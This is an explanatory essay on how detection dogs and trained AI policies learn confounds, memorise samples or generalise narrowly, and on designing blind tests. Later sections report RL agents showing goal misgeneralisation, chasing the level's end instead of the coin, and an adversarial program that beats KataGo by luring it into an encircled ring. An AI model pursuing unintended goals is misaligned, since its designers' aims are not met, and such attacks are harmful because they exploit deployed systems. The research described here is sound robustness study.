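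There is also a case for obedience. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Smitha Milli and colleagues showed mathematically that when people give imperfect orders, a robot that works out what they really want can serve them better than one that follows orders literally. But this advantage can disappear if the robot misunderstands what they care about, so the researchers suggested that robots should lean towards obedience.

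Guide-dog schools limit this risk by allowing the dog to refuse to move into danger but not to choose a different destination. Most refusals also leave the dog and handler standing at the kerb, where a mistake does little harm. A robot could work under the same restriction, although stopping isn't always safe, for instance halfway across a road.

### Robot guide dogs

Some robot guides already divide the work in a similar way. In *Seeing-Eye Quadruped Navigation with Force Responsive Locomotion Control* (2023), David DeFazio and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a robot to keep its balance when a person tugged on it. A separately trained program estimated the tug's direction, which served as the command. The robot did not know the destination. The person steered, while a planning program took them around nearby obstacles. The researchers demonstrated the system with a blindfolded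 person.

The human partner needs training too. *CANINE* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that coaches people to go through a doorway with a robot guide. It divides the task into reaching the door, opening it and entering the room, and has the user practise whichever part they do worst. After each attempt, the system uses AI models that process images and language to identify what went wrong and give spoken advice, such as to stand further from the robot. The models can also adjust the robot's behaviour for the next attempt, but they don't control its movements from moment to moment.

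Blindfolded people learned faster with this coaching than with general instructions, and they still performed better two weeks later. The system also helped the one visually impaired person who tried it. Blindfolded volunteers are suitable for early tests in a doorway, but would be a poor choice for testing refusals at a road. Because they haven't spent years learning to judge traffic by ear, they would give different commands from an experienced blind pedestrian and might trust the robot for different reasons.

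## Preparing for unfamiliar places, samples and targets

A working dog will meet places, people and targets that its trainer couldn't provide in advance. Whether it copes depends on what it learned in training, and a dog can score excellently there without learning the right thing. It may have memorised the individual training samples. It may have learned a confound, a feature that accompanies the target in training, instead of the target itself. Or it may have learned the real target too narrowly, so that it ignores other versions.

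These problems are hard to tell apart during training, but they lead to different mistakes later and need different remedies:

| What the dog learned | Mistakes with new samples | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The individual training samples | Guesses | Many more samples, each used once |
| A confound | Alerts to non-targets that have the confound and misses targets that lack it | Samples in which the confound no longer predicts the reward |
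| A narrow version of the target | Misses unusual targets, with few extra false alerts | Training with the missing versions |

### Memorising the samples

Elliker, Sommerville and colleagues tried to train ten dogs to recognise urine from men with prostate cancer (*Key considerations for the experimental training and evaluation of cancer odour detection*, 2014). One team collected all the samples at one hospital in the same way, so the dogs had little chance of using differences in handling. The researchers used training samples from 50 men with cancer and 67 without in total, but new samples arrived in small batches, so the dogs sometimes smelled urine from the same man many times.

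The dogs first learned to find a cancer sample among empty tubes, then among control samples. Only three dogs got as far as the control samples, and two of them did better than chance. The better of the two, a nine-year-old Labrador, was right in 80% of its last 30 training runs. The cancer samples in those runs came from just 12 men.

The researchers then tested the Labrador on 15 rows of four samples, all from new donors, and nobody present knew the answers. It found the cancer sample in 2 of the 15 rows, when guessing would have found nearly four. The handler had rewarded every choice, right or wrong, which might have led the dog to stop trying. So the researchers trained it for about eight more months and tested it again, this time with a referee who told the handler at once whether each choice was correct. The Labrador found 2 of 16, and the other dog, a border collie, found 4 of 16,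 the number expected from guessing.

Before the tests, the team had been convinced that the Labrador could smell cancer. In an earlier check with new samples, the dog had been right in 6 of 8 runs. That may have been luck, or the dog could have learned to ignore some of the control samples. The eight runs used only 11 of them, so it presumably met some more than once.

Memorisation is the most likely explanation for these results, but Elliker and colleagues did not test it directly, which they could have done by mixing familiar and new donors in the same test. A dog that had memorised its samples would do well only with the familiar donors, while one that had lost interest would do badly with both. They advise using each donor once if possible and including control samples from the start. A dog that begins with cancer samples and empty tubes can succeed without learning to tell one man's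 urine from another's.

### The smell of a test stick

Medical Detection Dogs, a British charity, had a different problem with the same disease. It had few control samples from the hospital that supplied its cancer samples, so it collected more at its own public events. *A Lesson in Standardization* (Guest, Harris and colleagues, 2020) describes what happened to the six dogs that trained with these samples.

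The dogs at first averaged 93.5% sensitivity and 87.9% specificity on 21 cancer samples from the hospital and 215 controls from the events. Then the trainers added 79 controls from healthy staff, relatives and friends at the hospital. Average specificity fell to 67.3% because the dogs kept alerting to the new controls. Martha's specificity fell from 78% to 43%, while Karry's fell only from 90% to 83%. The trainers had been adding new samples all along without trouble, so unfamiliarity was an unlikely cause.

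The team followed the samples from collection to the training room and found three possible differences between hospital and event samples: where the empty pots were stored, where the donor gave the sample, and which organisation's staff processed it. Five healthy volunteers then provided seven samples with different combinations of these features. The dogs smelled each sample repeatedly among their usual ones, and the researchers used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature affected false alerts.

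Where the samples were processed had the largest effect, with an odds ratio of 4.32, so a dog that correctly ignored half of the hospital-processed controls would be expected to ignore about 81% of those processed by the charity. Pots stored at the hospital also led to more false alerts, but the effect was smaller.

When the team watched the processing again, they noticed that hospital staff dipped a urine test stick into the sample, while the charity's staff poured a little urine onto the stick. Every cancer sample had therefore touched a stick, and the original controls had not. The dogs had probably learned to use the smell of the stick.

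The experiment was not fully conclusive. The seven samples covered only five of the eight possible combinations, and only one came from outside the hospital. No volunteer provided urine for both processing methods, so differences between people could account for part of the effect. The researchers also never tested the stick on its own, which they could have done by dividing one person's urine between two pots and dipping a stick into one. Still, the stick explains why the false alerts began when they did, and nobody has proposed a better explanation.

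The charity then standardised the processing and retrained the dogs with hundreds of presentations, including urine from patients with other urological conditions. Three dogs learned the new task, with specificities of 78–81%, but the other three could not be retrained. One of these, Kim, had been the least affected by the processing method, so a dog's reliance on the confound did not reliably predict whether it could be retrained.

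Guest and colleagues recommend taking targets and controls from the same place and handling them identically. If that is impossible, trainers should use many collection sites and methods for both, so that no site or method predicts the reward. People can also introduce a confound without realising it, as the next section explains.

### Dogs sent under tanks

The most famous story of a confound in dog training is much less certain. During the Second World War, the Soviet army trained dogs to look for food beneath tanks, then sent them under German tanks carrying explosives. In a popular version of the story, the dogs ran under Soviet tanks instead, because they had trained with diesel tanks and German tanks burned petrol.

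The programme was real, and accounts of it commonly describe dogs that took fright at moving tanks and gunfire and ran back to their own side. The fuel explanation comes mainly from later retellings, and no published training record or experiment seems to support it. It also fits the equipment poorly, because the T-26 and most of the BT series, which made up the bulk of the Soviet tank force in 1941, ran on petrol, as German tanks did.

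A frightened dog may run home regardless of how the tanks smell. Even a dog that clearly preferred Soviet tanks could have been responding to their shape or sound. The story illustrates well how a confound could arise, but it isn't good evidence that the dogs' training had one.

### Targets that dogs do not recognise

An explosives dog has to find bombs that differ from its training samples. Ammonium nitrate, for example, is a fertiliser ingredient that bomb-makers combine with many fuels. Dorman, Foster and Lazarowski (2021), in *Training with Multiple Structurally Related Odorants Fails to Improve Generalization*, tested whether learning several forms of it would help dogs recognise a new mixture.

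Five dogs learned two forms of ammonium nitrate, and five learned six, including ground, pelleted and fertiliser versions. Each dog then had ten unrewarded trials in which it chose between ammonium nitrate mixed with aluminium flakes and aluminium flakes alone. The dogs that had learned two forms were right 56% of the time, and those that had learned six, 54%. Neither result was significantly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

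The dogs also got worse at odours they already knew. They had needed at least 80% in a session to pass training, but in the test sessions they were right only about 63% of the time with familiar odours. The unrewarded trials may have put them off. The experiment therefore shows that these dogs did not recognise the mixture under these conditions, but it provides little evidence about whether more variety in training, with six odours rather than two, helps.

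Quantity can matter too. In a real incident, two certified explosives dogs sniffed an abandoned bag in a field and did not alert. It contained 13 kg of explosive, mostly ammonium nitrate and fuel oil. Their agency normally trained with 30 g. Aviles-Rosa, McGuinness and Hall (2021), in *Case Study*, report the tests that it then ran with all seven of its dogs, whose handlers did not know where the explosives were:

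| Target | Dogs that found it |
|---|---|
| 30 g of the usual training explosive, in a bag in a field | 7 of 7 |
| The 13 kg from the incident, in a bag in a field | 2 of 7 |
| 30 g taken from the 13 kg, in a row of five boxes, first attempt | 5 of 7 |
| The 13 kg again, in a row of three bags, after training with 30 g of it, first attempt | 3 of 7 |
| The same, third attempt | 6 of 7 |

The two dogs that alerted to the 13 kg in the field also alerted to bags of newspaper, so they may have been guessing. Every dog found the usual training explosive in the field, so the location did not cause the misses. The unfamiliar recipe may have caused some of them, since two dogs missed the 30 g sample taken from the bag. But even after the dogs had learned that sample, only three recognised 13 kg of the same material at the first attempt, about as many as would be expected if they were guessing among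 three bags.

A dog may miss a smell because there is too much of it. People often describe the same chemical as a different smell when its concentration changes a hundredfold, and the agency's bag held 433 times the usual quantity. In the odour-dilution study from the first section, dogs generalised without further training only to about a tenfold change. Aviles-Rosa and colleagues did not measure how much odour escaped from the bag, so they could not tell how different the two quantities smelled. When rewarded for correct alerts, most of the dogs learned to alert to the larger quantity within three attempts.

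### Sealed parcels

A dog can also know an odour well and still search for it in the wrong way. In *Improving Explosive Detection Dog Performance in Sealed Parcel Searches*, Bunker, Calabrese and colleagues (2026) had 13 certified dog teams each search ten taped cardboard boxes. One box held C4, a plastic explosive, and another held TNT. The teams found only 7 of the 26 targets (27%).

The researchers then tested the dogs with ammunition boxes that had holes in the lids. All 13 dogs found the C4, so they knew its smell, but only two found the TNT. In an earlier study, trainers had watched dogs punch the tops of parcels with their noses. This works if the flaps are only folded, as they often are in training, but a taped parcel releases odour mainly at the seams and corners.

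Each dog then had less than half an hour of training. It practised finding TNT, then worked through parcels with progressively fewer and smaller holes near one corner. The handler first marked and rewarded it for sniffing at the holes, and later for giving its full alert. When the teams searched ten taped boxes again, they found 16 of the 26 targets (62%). Eight teams improved and none got worse.

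The study had no control group, as Bunker and colleagues acknowledge, so the improvement may well have come partly from practice with the test. In the earlier study, 54 certified teams improved without this training course, finding 5% of the targets in taped parcels on the first day and 67% on the second. A comparison group that searched the boxes twice with no training in between would have shown how much teams improve through practice alone.

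The dogs also became more willing to alert. False alerts rose from 5 to 14 out of 104 boxes without explosives. In the standard model of detection, a team that became this much more willing to alert, but no better at telling targets from non-targets, would have gone from finding 27% of targets to about 48%. By this rough estimate, the greater willingness to alert could explain more than half of the improvement.

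### When varied examples help

Varied training does not always prevent these failures. Elliker and colleagues trained dogs with 50 cancer samples, and the dogs still failed. In another experiment, dogs trained with 40 odours recognised new ones.

*Odour generalisation and detection dog training* (Caldicott, Pike and colleagues, 2024) describes that experiment, which used accelerants, the fuels arsonists use to start fires. One group of dogs got rewards according to whether an accelerant was present on a variety of burned and unburned materials. For a comparison group, no such rule determined which odours were rewarded. The comparison dogs failed to learn the task, which suggests that memorising 40 odours was too hard. The other dogs learned it and went on to recognise accelerants they had not met before.

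This suggests that variety works when finding what the examples have in common is easier than memorising them. The Labrador in the cancer study could apparently manage by memorising the urine of about 12 men at a time. The number of samples needed to prevent this is unknown, but it probably depends on how distinctive each sample is and how strong the common odour is.

Varying the background can help even when the target stays the same. In *Odor mixture training enhances dogs' olfactory detection of Home-Made Explosive precursors*, Hall and Wynne (2018) used a machine that mixed a new blend of odours for each trial. Some dogs learned to detect an explosive ingredient within these blends. Others learned to detect the pure ingredient and to ignore blends that did not contain it. After 25 days, both groups had to find the ingredient in blends, some with new odours. The dogs that had learned to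 find it in blends did as well as before, while the others began to miss it.

The two groups then swapped methods and learned a second ingredient, so the result did not depend entirely on which dogs were in which group, though there were only four dogs. The dogs trained on the pure ingredient also faced a bigger change in the test, because blends containing the target were completely new to them. They improved over six days of rewarded practice.

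The order of training matters as well. Kane, Cupp and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of training paradigm on dogs' (Canis familiaris) acquisition and generalization*, randomly assigned 22 dogs to three ways of learning eight explosives. Some dogs learned one explosive at a time. Others began with a "stew", in which the odours of four explosives were blended. The third group, called intermixed, met several explosives separately within each session. The dogs then smelled 14 versions they had not trained with:

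| | One at a time | Stew first | Intermixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts to new kinds of TNT | 28% | 25% | 72% |
| Alerts to new plastic explosives | 3% | 6% | 19% |
| Alerts to new harmless odours | 2% | 4% | 7% |

Intermixed training helped a lot with TNT, but the dogs still missed most of the new plastic explosives. Dogs trained on the stew mainly learned to recognise C4, whose strong smell apparently kept them from learning the others. Intermixed training may have worked better partly because long practice with a single sample makes a dog more particular about what counts as a match. But the intermixed dogs also gave more false alerts, so they may simply have been more willing to alert to an unfamiliar smell.

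The dogs were especially likely to alert to PVC, a common plastic containing a softening chemical that also occurs in several of the explosives. That chemical may help dogs recognise some real explosives, but a dog that relied on it too heavily would have learned another confound.

A trainer should vary the features likely to change in service, such as the recipe, quantity, container and background, and include non-targets that share those features. Adding more cancer donors would not have solved the charity's problem if every cancer sample had still touched a test stick and no control sample had.

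### The coin at the end of the level

Policies can memorise their training examples too. To study this, researchers designed CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past enemies to reach a coin. Its levels are computer-generated, so researchers can train an agent on some and test it on others. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Karl Cobbe and colleagues found that agents did worse on new levels than on familiar ones, even after training on 16,000 levels.

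Training on many more levels reduces memorisation, but doesn't remove a confound that all the levels share. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent trained on a version of CoinRun that gave 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but usually ran past the coin to the end.

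They call this goal misgeneralisation. A policy keeps its skills in a new situation but behaves as if it were pursuing something other than what its designer intended. An agent that fell into every pit would instead show a failure of capability. "Goal" here describes the pattern of behaviour and doesn't require the agent to want anything. The reward function was correct throughout, which separates this failure from the faulty rewards described earlier.

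As with the cancer dogs, a success rate can hide the problem unless it is compared with what chance would produce. In a later experiment described in *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent collected the moved coin in 59% of levels, but a baseline agent collected it in 55.5%, because the coin is often in the agent's path.

Langosco and colleagues found similar failures in mazes. An agent that had always found cheese in the top right corner kept going there after the cheese moved. Another agent, trained to reach a yellow diagonal line, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Its training had not rewarded shape over colour, so a designer who cared about lines would have needed to include yellow objects that gave no reward.

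In a third game, the agent was rewarded only for opening chests, and it had to collect keys to open them. Keys were scarce during training, so going after them served the agent well. When the researchers made keys plentiful, the agent usually still collected them all before opening the remaining chests, even though the extra keys were useless.

### How much variety a policy needs

Adding the missing variety can work very well. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere. The cheese maze was harder, and the agent kept using location as a guide until the cheese had appeared across quite a large area.

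Robot designers use the same idea under the name domain randomisation. They vary the simulator's settings, such as floor friction, robot weight and motor delay, between training runs. A policy trained at many levels of friction can't depend on one exact value, so it is more likely to work on a real floor whose friction nobody has measured. This resembles training a dog with a new background odour in every trial.

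Varying physical properties in simulation works only for the properties the designer thinks to vary. The method in the 2026 humanoid walking study from the first section was meant to reduce this dependence. It disturbs the forces at the simulated joints in ways that depend on what the robot is doing, rather than varying only a fixed list of properties. The resulting policies coped better with mismatches absent from training. Varying the robot's body can also help, as the earlier study of about 1,000 computer-generated robots showed.

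Randomisation can still fail if the informative cases are too rare. Suppose the cheese is in the corner in 990 of 1,000 mazes. A policy that always goes to the corner earns an average of 0.99 points, and one that always finds the cheese earns 1. If training stops when the policy is within 0.02 of the best possible average, it could end with either policy. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this result.

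Their remedy is to choose training levels by regret, which measures how much better the agent could have done:

regret = best possible return in the level − the agent's return

The corner-seeking policy has a regret of 0 in the 990 ordinary mazes and 1 in the other ten. A second program searches for high-regret mazes, so it keeps presenting mazes from those ten. The policy's average score then falls to 0 until the policy learns to look for the cheese.

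Choosing the levels with the lowest scores would be less reliable. A maze with the cheese walled off always gives a score of 0, but there is nothing to learn from it. Its regret is also 0, because no policy could have reached the cheese.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that a policy with near-minimal worst-case regret will also perform nearly as well as possible on the intended goal in any mix of the available levels. Real algorithms only approximate this. In experiments with simulated grid worlds, ordinary randomisation produced goal misgeneralisation when the informative levels were rare. The regret-based methods were more robust but also failed sometimes.

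The approach also needs a simulator that can produce the informative levels and a reward function that is correct in those levels. The dog charity had no way to generate new urine samples and no reason to suspect the test stick. But once it had hospital controls, choosing samples based on the dogs' mistakes would have led its trainers to use those controls more often.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

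Even very long training can leave a policy with strange weaknesses. KataGo is a Go program that learned by playing against itself and became much stronger than any human player. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained another program specifically to beat it. That program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

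The attacker was poor at ordinary Go, but it won by luring KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then surrounding the ring. KataGo didn't respond to the danger until it was too late to save the stones. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, learned the trick and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program without help from a computer.

This is closest to narrow generalisation. KataGo had played an enormous number of games, but only against versions of itself, which presumably seldom built such rings on purpose. A dog that has searched thousands of loosely folded boxes may have a similar gap when it meets a taped one. But the attacker searched for positions that KataGo misjudged, whereas the tape isn't meant to fool the dog.

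In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2025), Tom Tseng, Euan McLean and colleagues tested three ways to defend the program against the attack: training on hand-made positions, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different type of neural network. Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood a newly trained attacker. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the ring. So KataGo could learn to counter particular versions of the attack without learning to handle rings in general, much as a dog can learn to detect six forms of ammonium nitrate and miss a seventh.

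### Finding out what a policy has learned

The dog charity's method of changing one suspected cue at a time would also work on a policy, and would work better in a simulator. Langosco and colleagues did something similar with a CoinRun agent that might have learned either to move right or to go to the wall at the end of the level, since the two always went together in training. Further tests suggested that it had learned to move right.

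A fuller version could independently vary whether the coin is at the end, whether there is a wall there, and whether the level runs right or left, giving eight combinations. An engineer could run 1,000 levels of each, keeping the enemies and pits the same except reversed in half the levels. If the agent always went right, regardless of the coin and the wall, the cause would be much clearer than it was with seven urine samples from five people.

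The agent would also stay the same throughout a test, provided that nobody updated its parameters, whereas testing can change a dog. The dogs in the ammonium nitrate study got worse at familiar odours during testing, while the agency's dogs improved because they got rewards for finding the 13 kg bag. An engineer can give every test to an identical copy of the policy and reset any memory it has between trials.

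Mass simulation helps find rare failures. If a policy fails in one level out of 10,000, testing it on 30,000 random levels gives about a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. No dog could do that many searches for a single test. But random testing would be a poor way to find the weakness in the Go program KataGo, because an ordinary opponent would hardly ever set up the position that exposes it. Finding it took an attacker that learned from its successes.

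The factorial method also requires someone to suspect the right feature. Guest and colleagues first identified processing as a broad category, and noticed the stick only by watching people work. An engineer might likewise need to examine how the simulator produces its images or sensor readings. If the confound is missing from the simulator, as an odd reflection on a real floor might be, the tests have to use the real robot, which makes them slower and harder to repeat exactly.

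Correcting a policy is also easier in some ways. The charity had to give up on half its dogs, but an engineer can return to a copy saved before the policy learned the confound, or retrain from random parameters on better levels. Retraining on the same levels may not help, because the failure appeared consistently across random seeds in the CoinRun experiments.

Copying also removes a way to catch mistakes. Martha relied heavily on the processing method and Kim hardly did, so their trainers could have spotted a problem when the two dogs disagreed. A thousand robots running the same policy would all make the same mistake. Even independently trained policies can share a weakness. The attack on KataGo also worked, without further training, against other superhuman Go programs.

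## Testing without help from the handler

People can be confounds too. If a handler knows where the target is and slows down near it, a dog can find it by watching the handler instead of using its nose. The dog will pass every test in which the handler knows the answer, but may fail in service, where nobody knows where the target is. Psychologists learned to guard against this kind of cueing from the case of a horse called Clever Hans.

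### How Pfungst tested Clever Hans

In Berlin in 1904, a horse called Hans seemed able to count, read and do arithmetic, giving his answers by tapping a front foot. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, had spent years teaching him. A commission of experts watched Hans and found no trickery. In *Clever Hans* (1907), Oskar Pfungst describes the experiments he then ran, mostly in a tent in von Osten's courtyard.

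Pfungst first varied whether the questioner knew the answer. He showed Hans number cards. When the questioner knew the number, Hans tapped it correctly in 98% of 42 tests. When nobody present could see the card, Hans was right in 8% of 49 tests. Pfungst alternated the two kinds of test, so a tired or stubborn horse would have done badly at both. In another experiment, von Osten and Pfungst each whispered a number in Hans's ear and asked for the sum, which neither man knew. Hans got 3 of 31 right. After the men told each other their numbers and asked again, he got 29 of 31 right.

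Hans was evidently getting some cue from the questioner, so Pfungst set out to find which sense Hans used. With large blinders on, Hans was right in 89% of the 56 tests in which he could see the questioner and in only 2 of the 35 in which he couldn't. In another 11 tests, Pfungst couldn't tell whether Hans had seen the questioner, because Hans strained so hard to look round the blinders.

Pfungst separately counted the tests in which Hans might have seen the questioner. In tests with smaller blinders, Hans was right 24% of the time when he definitely couldn't see the questioner and 72% of the time when it was unclear whether he could. If Pfungst had combined the two groups, Hans would have scored about 53% while supposedly unable to see the questioner.

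Pfungst found the cue by watching von Osten closely. After asking a question, von Osten leaned forward very slightly to watch the horse's foot, and Hans started tapping. When Hans reached the right number, von Osten's head jerked up a little, and Hans stopped. Von Osten did not know he was making these movements. Other people who got correct answers from Hans made them too.

Pfungst then produced the cue on purpose. When he asked for 13 but stayed bent over until the count reached 20, Hans tapped 20. Hans also started tapping when Pfungst stooped to write a note without asking a question. The investigation is convincing because the correct answers stopped when Pfungst took the cue away, and he could get whatever answer he liked by supplying it.

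In one apparent exception, Hans got 4 of 14 questions about dates right, although the questioner didn't know the answers. But the horse's keeper was standing nearby and had worked out those four. Pfungst concluded that nobody present should know the answer, which is now the rule for double-blind tests.

### Alerts in an empty church

*Handler beliefs affect scent detection dog outcomes*, by Lisa Lit, Julie Schweitzer and Anita Oberbauer (2011), looked for a similar effect in 18 certified police teams that searched for drugs, explosives or both. The teams searched each of four rooms in a church twice. The researchers told the handlers that each room might contain up to three targets, and that red paper marked a target's location in two of the rooms. There were no targets, so every alert was false. The researchers hid sausage and tennis balls as decoys in two rooms, one of which also had red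 paper.

The handlers reported 225 alerts. According to the trade site AviationPros, only 21 of the 144 searches had none. It gives these figures for alerts at the marked or baited spots:

| What was at the spot | Alerts, out of a possible 36 |
|---|---|
| Red paper | 32 |
| Red paper and a decoy | 30 |
| A decoy | 17 |

The paper therefore attracted more alerts than sausage did, but it mostly affected where the alerts happened. The average number per search was about the same in all four rooms, including the one with neither paper nor decoys. Handlers expected targets there too, because the researchers had told them to. The study had no room that handlers believed to be empty, so it can't show how many of the 225 alerts came from handlers expecting a target.

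The study's main limit is that the handlers called the alerts. An observer wrote down the location whenever a handler reported an alert (UC Davis, 2011), but nobody separately recorded what the dog did. A handler might have lingered by the red paper until the dog sat, as von Osten's posture had controlled Hans. The dog might instead have sniffed the spot with interest, which the handler took for an alert, or it might have done nothing unusual. In the first case handlers need to stop giving cues, while in the other two they need to judge the dog more strictly. Lit, who used to handle detection dogs, called for the experiment to be repeated with video.

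Misreading is quite plausible because handlers often don't wait for the full alert. Lazarowski and colleagues say that many act on a "change of behaviour", a reaction they recognise as the dog noticing its target. With a real bomb, waiting for the dog to sit could be dangerous. But deciding what counts as a change is subjective, and a handler who has just seen a red marker will find it hard to judge reliably.

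The study was unpopular with many of the people it concerned. WSIU, a public broadcaster, reports that Lit later called it "a real career-ender" and that some handlers don't believe unconscious cueing is possible. Ensminger and Papet warned in the title of their 2011 legal article, *Cueing and Probable Cause*, that such research might increase defence lawyers' attacks on dog evidence.

### When handlers know how many targets there are

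DeChant, Ford and Hall (2020), in *Effect of Handler Knowledge of the Detection Task on Canine Search Behavior*, gave handlers true rather than false information. They tested 20 professional teams and 39 sport teams, whose dogs search for scented oils in competitions. Each team searched three areas. The first two had one target each and the third had none. Half the handlers knew that there were exactly two targets and that one area was blank, while the other half knew only that there were three areas.

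In the blank area, sport handlers who didn't know the number of targets searched 69 seconds longer than those who did, and their dogs looked back at them about three times as often. Among professional teams, neither measure differed significantly. Handlers' knowledge also made no significant difference to false alerts. In the blank area, 40% of professional teams and 51% of sport teams gave at least one.

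The comparison was weaker than it sounds. Many teams missed a target in the first two areas, so handlers who knew there were two targets could reasonably expect another in the third. The two groups reported similar expectations about the blank area afterwards, and each group had only ten professional teams. But of the eight sport handlers who knew the number and had already found both targets, two still called an alert in the blank area, perhaps because they trusted their dogs more than the instructions.

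The two experiments don't really contradict each other. Red paper gives a handler a particular place to linger, but knowing that there are two targets doesn't. Handlers called the alerts in both studies, so we can't tell from either how often the dogs themselves alerted.

DeChant and colleagues used their videos to study the targets that teams missed. Professional dogs sniffed at the missed target for 9.5 seconds longer than at a similar spot nearby. In some of these cases, the dog had probably noticed the odour but hadn't given an alert the handler could recognise.

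The researchers also compared what they called single-blind and double-blind searches and found similar accuracy in both. In the double-blind searches, however, the judge still knew where the target was and faced the wall. This kept her from giving visual cues in response to the dog's behaviour, but she was still in the room. She was also trained to avoid unintended cues, and with a less careful judge, teams might score higher by picking up on those cues.

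### Mantrailing at a crossroads

In mantrailing, a dog smells something a person has worn and tries to follow that person's trail while ignoring everyone else's. Police use it to look for missing people and suspects, and the results are sometimes presented in court. In *Initial trail selection in mantrailing dogs under double-blind field conditions*, Volmary (2026) tested whether 70 dogs could choose the right trail at the start.

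In one test, four strangers walked away from a crossroads in different directions. Each had supplied a worn sock, and a fifth sock came from someone who wasn't there. The handler picked one of five identical jars at random and let the dog smell the sock inside. The dog then had to follow the matching trail or, if it had smelled the fifth sock, follow no trail. A dog that always chose a trail at random would be right a quarter of the time with the first four socks and never with the fifth, an average of 20%.

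The dogs were right in 18% of 94 trials. That figure includes retests of teams that had done well or shown some promise, so the first round is the better guide. In that round, 14 of the 70 teams (20%) were right. Volmary then retested those 14 teams and 6 whose results had been unclear. Only 3 of the 20 succeeded, and none of the 5 teams that returned for a third round did. A handler who stopped after one lucky success could easily have concluded that the dog was reliable.

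This doesn't settle what experienced police dogs can do. Although the paper's abstract describes all 70 dogs as operational, they came from operational, sport and recreational settings, and only about 60% had passed a full or partial examination. If ten were experts that chose correctly 60% of the time and the rest guessed, the expected first-round score would be 6 + 12 = 18 out of 70, or 26%. With so few trials, a score of 14 wouldn't rule out this possibility. The retests make it less likely, since about 6 of the 20 teams should then have succeeded in the second round.

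The dogs also did badly on an easier task, with only one trail. In 72 of these tests, they set off in the right direction 28% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. Yet many of the dogs could follow a trail over long distances once they had chosen one. Something about the start may have been unusually hard, or the scoring may have missed dogs that needed time to find the right direction. Volmary thinks the task was easy, because the trails were shorter and fresher than in certification tests. But the dogs' failure to tell people apart is difficult to interpret, because they also failed when there was no other trail to confuse them.

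A better test of police dogs would use only experienced dogs, give each one many trials, and include a version they could pass. Until such a test has been done, a court shouldn't treat a trail as evidence of who walked it unless the dog that followed it has succeeded repeatedly in double-blind tests.

### Designing a sound test

These studies suggest six precautions:

1. Choose the hiding places with software or dice. People who try to place targets at random tend to avoid repeating a location, and a handler can learn their habits.
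2. Make sure that nobody with the dog knows where the targets are, including the judge and anyone filming.
3. Include blank searches, and don't tell the handler how many there are.
4. Use samples the dog has never smelled, and prepare the non-targets in the same way as the targets, so that a cue like the urine test stick can't give the answer away.
5. Decide on the number of searches beforehand, and include enough to distinguish a good dog from a lucky one.
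6. Record what the dog does separately from what the handler says about it.

Trainers often object to the second precaution because a handler who doesn't know the answer can't reward the dog. *Investigation of the Impact of Extraneous Odours on the Detection Capability* describes one way round this. The handler turned away from the dog while an operator watched by video. When the dog alerted, the operator typed in the box number, and software turned on a green or red light. Neither person knew the answer beforehand. The reward came slightly late, so the dog needed some practice with the delay.

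Hiding people behind a screen isn't always enough. Lazarowski and colleagues warn that a dog could learn from the sound of someone opening a pocket to get the reward ready, or from observers going quiet as it nears the target.

Most tests are less strict. Karpinsky, Browning and colleagues (2025), in *Explosive detection canines in the field*, tried out an American certification standard on working explosives teams. To pass, a team had to find at least 90% of the targets and give false alerts to fewer than 10% of the non-targets. None of the 54 teams with enough results passed. The best found 88% of the targets and gave false alerts to 6% of the non-targets. The evaluators knew where the explosives were, so any effect their behaviour had probably made the scores too high.

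The handlers' comments in Sucher, Medrano and colleagues (2026), *Insights from the field*, raise other problems with this test. The targets stayed in place from one dog to the next, and handlers worried that earlier dogs had left distracting traces. Some blamed false alerts on the unfamiliar containers, saying that their dogs had learned to expect a reward for anything unusual. Several wanted a list of possible distractors in advance. As Sucher and colleagues point out, a list would encourage trainers to teach their dogs to ignore those smells, and the test would no longer show how the dogs handle unexpected ones.

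### Whose mistake was it?

A team can miss a target because the dog never got near it, the dog smelled it but didn't alert, or the handler didn't notice the alert. Suppose a team searches for 20 targets. The handler leads the dog past 4 of them without letting it sniff. The dog sniffs the other 16 and alerts to 13, and the handler reports 12 of those alerts. The team's sensitivity is 12/20, or 60%, while the dog's sensitivity to the targets it sniffed is 13/16, or 81%. Of the 8 misses, more odour training could help only with the 3 where the dog sniffed the target but didn't alert.

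Police need the figure for the dog and handler as a team, because the dog won't be working alone. A trainer also needs the figure for the dog itself. In *Canine detection of chronic wasting disease (CWD) in laboratory and field settings*, two experimenters independently scored videos of each field test. If the handler had kept the dog from reaching a sample, they recorded a handler error instead of a miss by the dog. They also recorded when a handler accepted a false alert as a correct one. Lazarowski and colleagues describe another method, in which researchers choose points in the search area without telling the handler and check whether the dog visits each one.

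A false-alert rate is harder to calculate outside the laboratory. A row of ten boxes has a known number of non-targets, but a field has no fixed number of places where a dog might alert. Testers can instead report the share of blank searches (those with no target) that had a false alert, as long as they say how large each search was.

### How many searches are enough?

A dog that finds 18 of 20 targets has an observed sensitivity of 90%. But with only 20 trials, its true sensitivity could plausibly be between about 70% and 97% (the 95% confidence interval). If it found 180 of 200, the range would be about 85% to 93%.

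Testing also requires many blank searches. A dog that gives no false alerts in 20 blank searches might still have a long-run false alert rate of up to about 14%. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%, a tester would need 59 blank searches in a row without a false alert.

These calculations assume that each search provides fresh evidence. Two hundred searches with the same ten samples would measure performance on those samples quite precisely but provide much less evidence about performance on new ones. Testing one dog 200 times would likewise provide much less evidence about dogs in general than about that dog.

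### Why most alerts can be wrong

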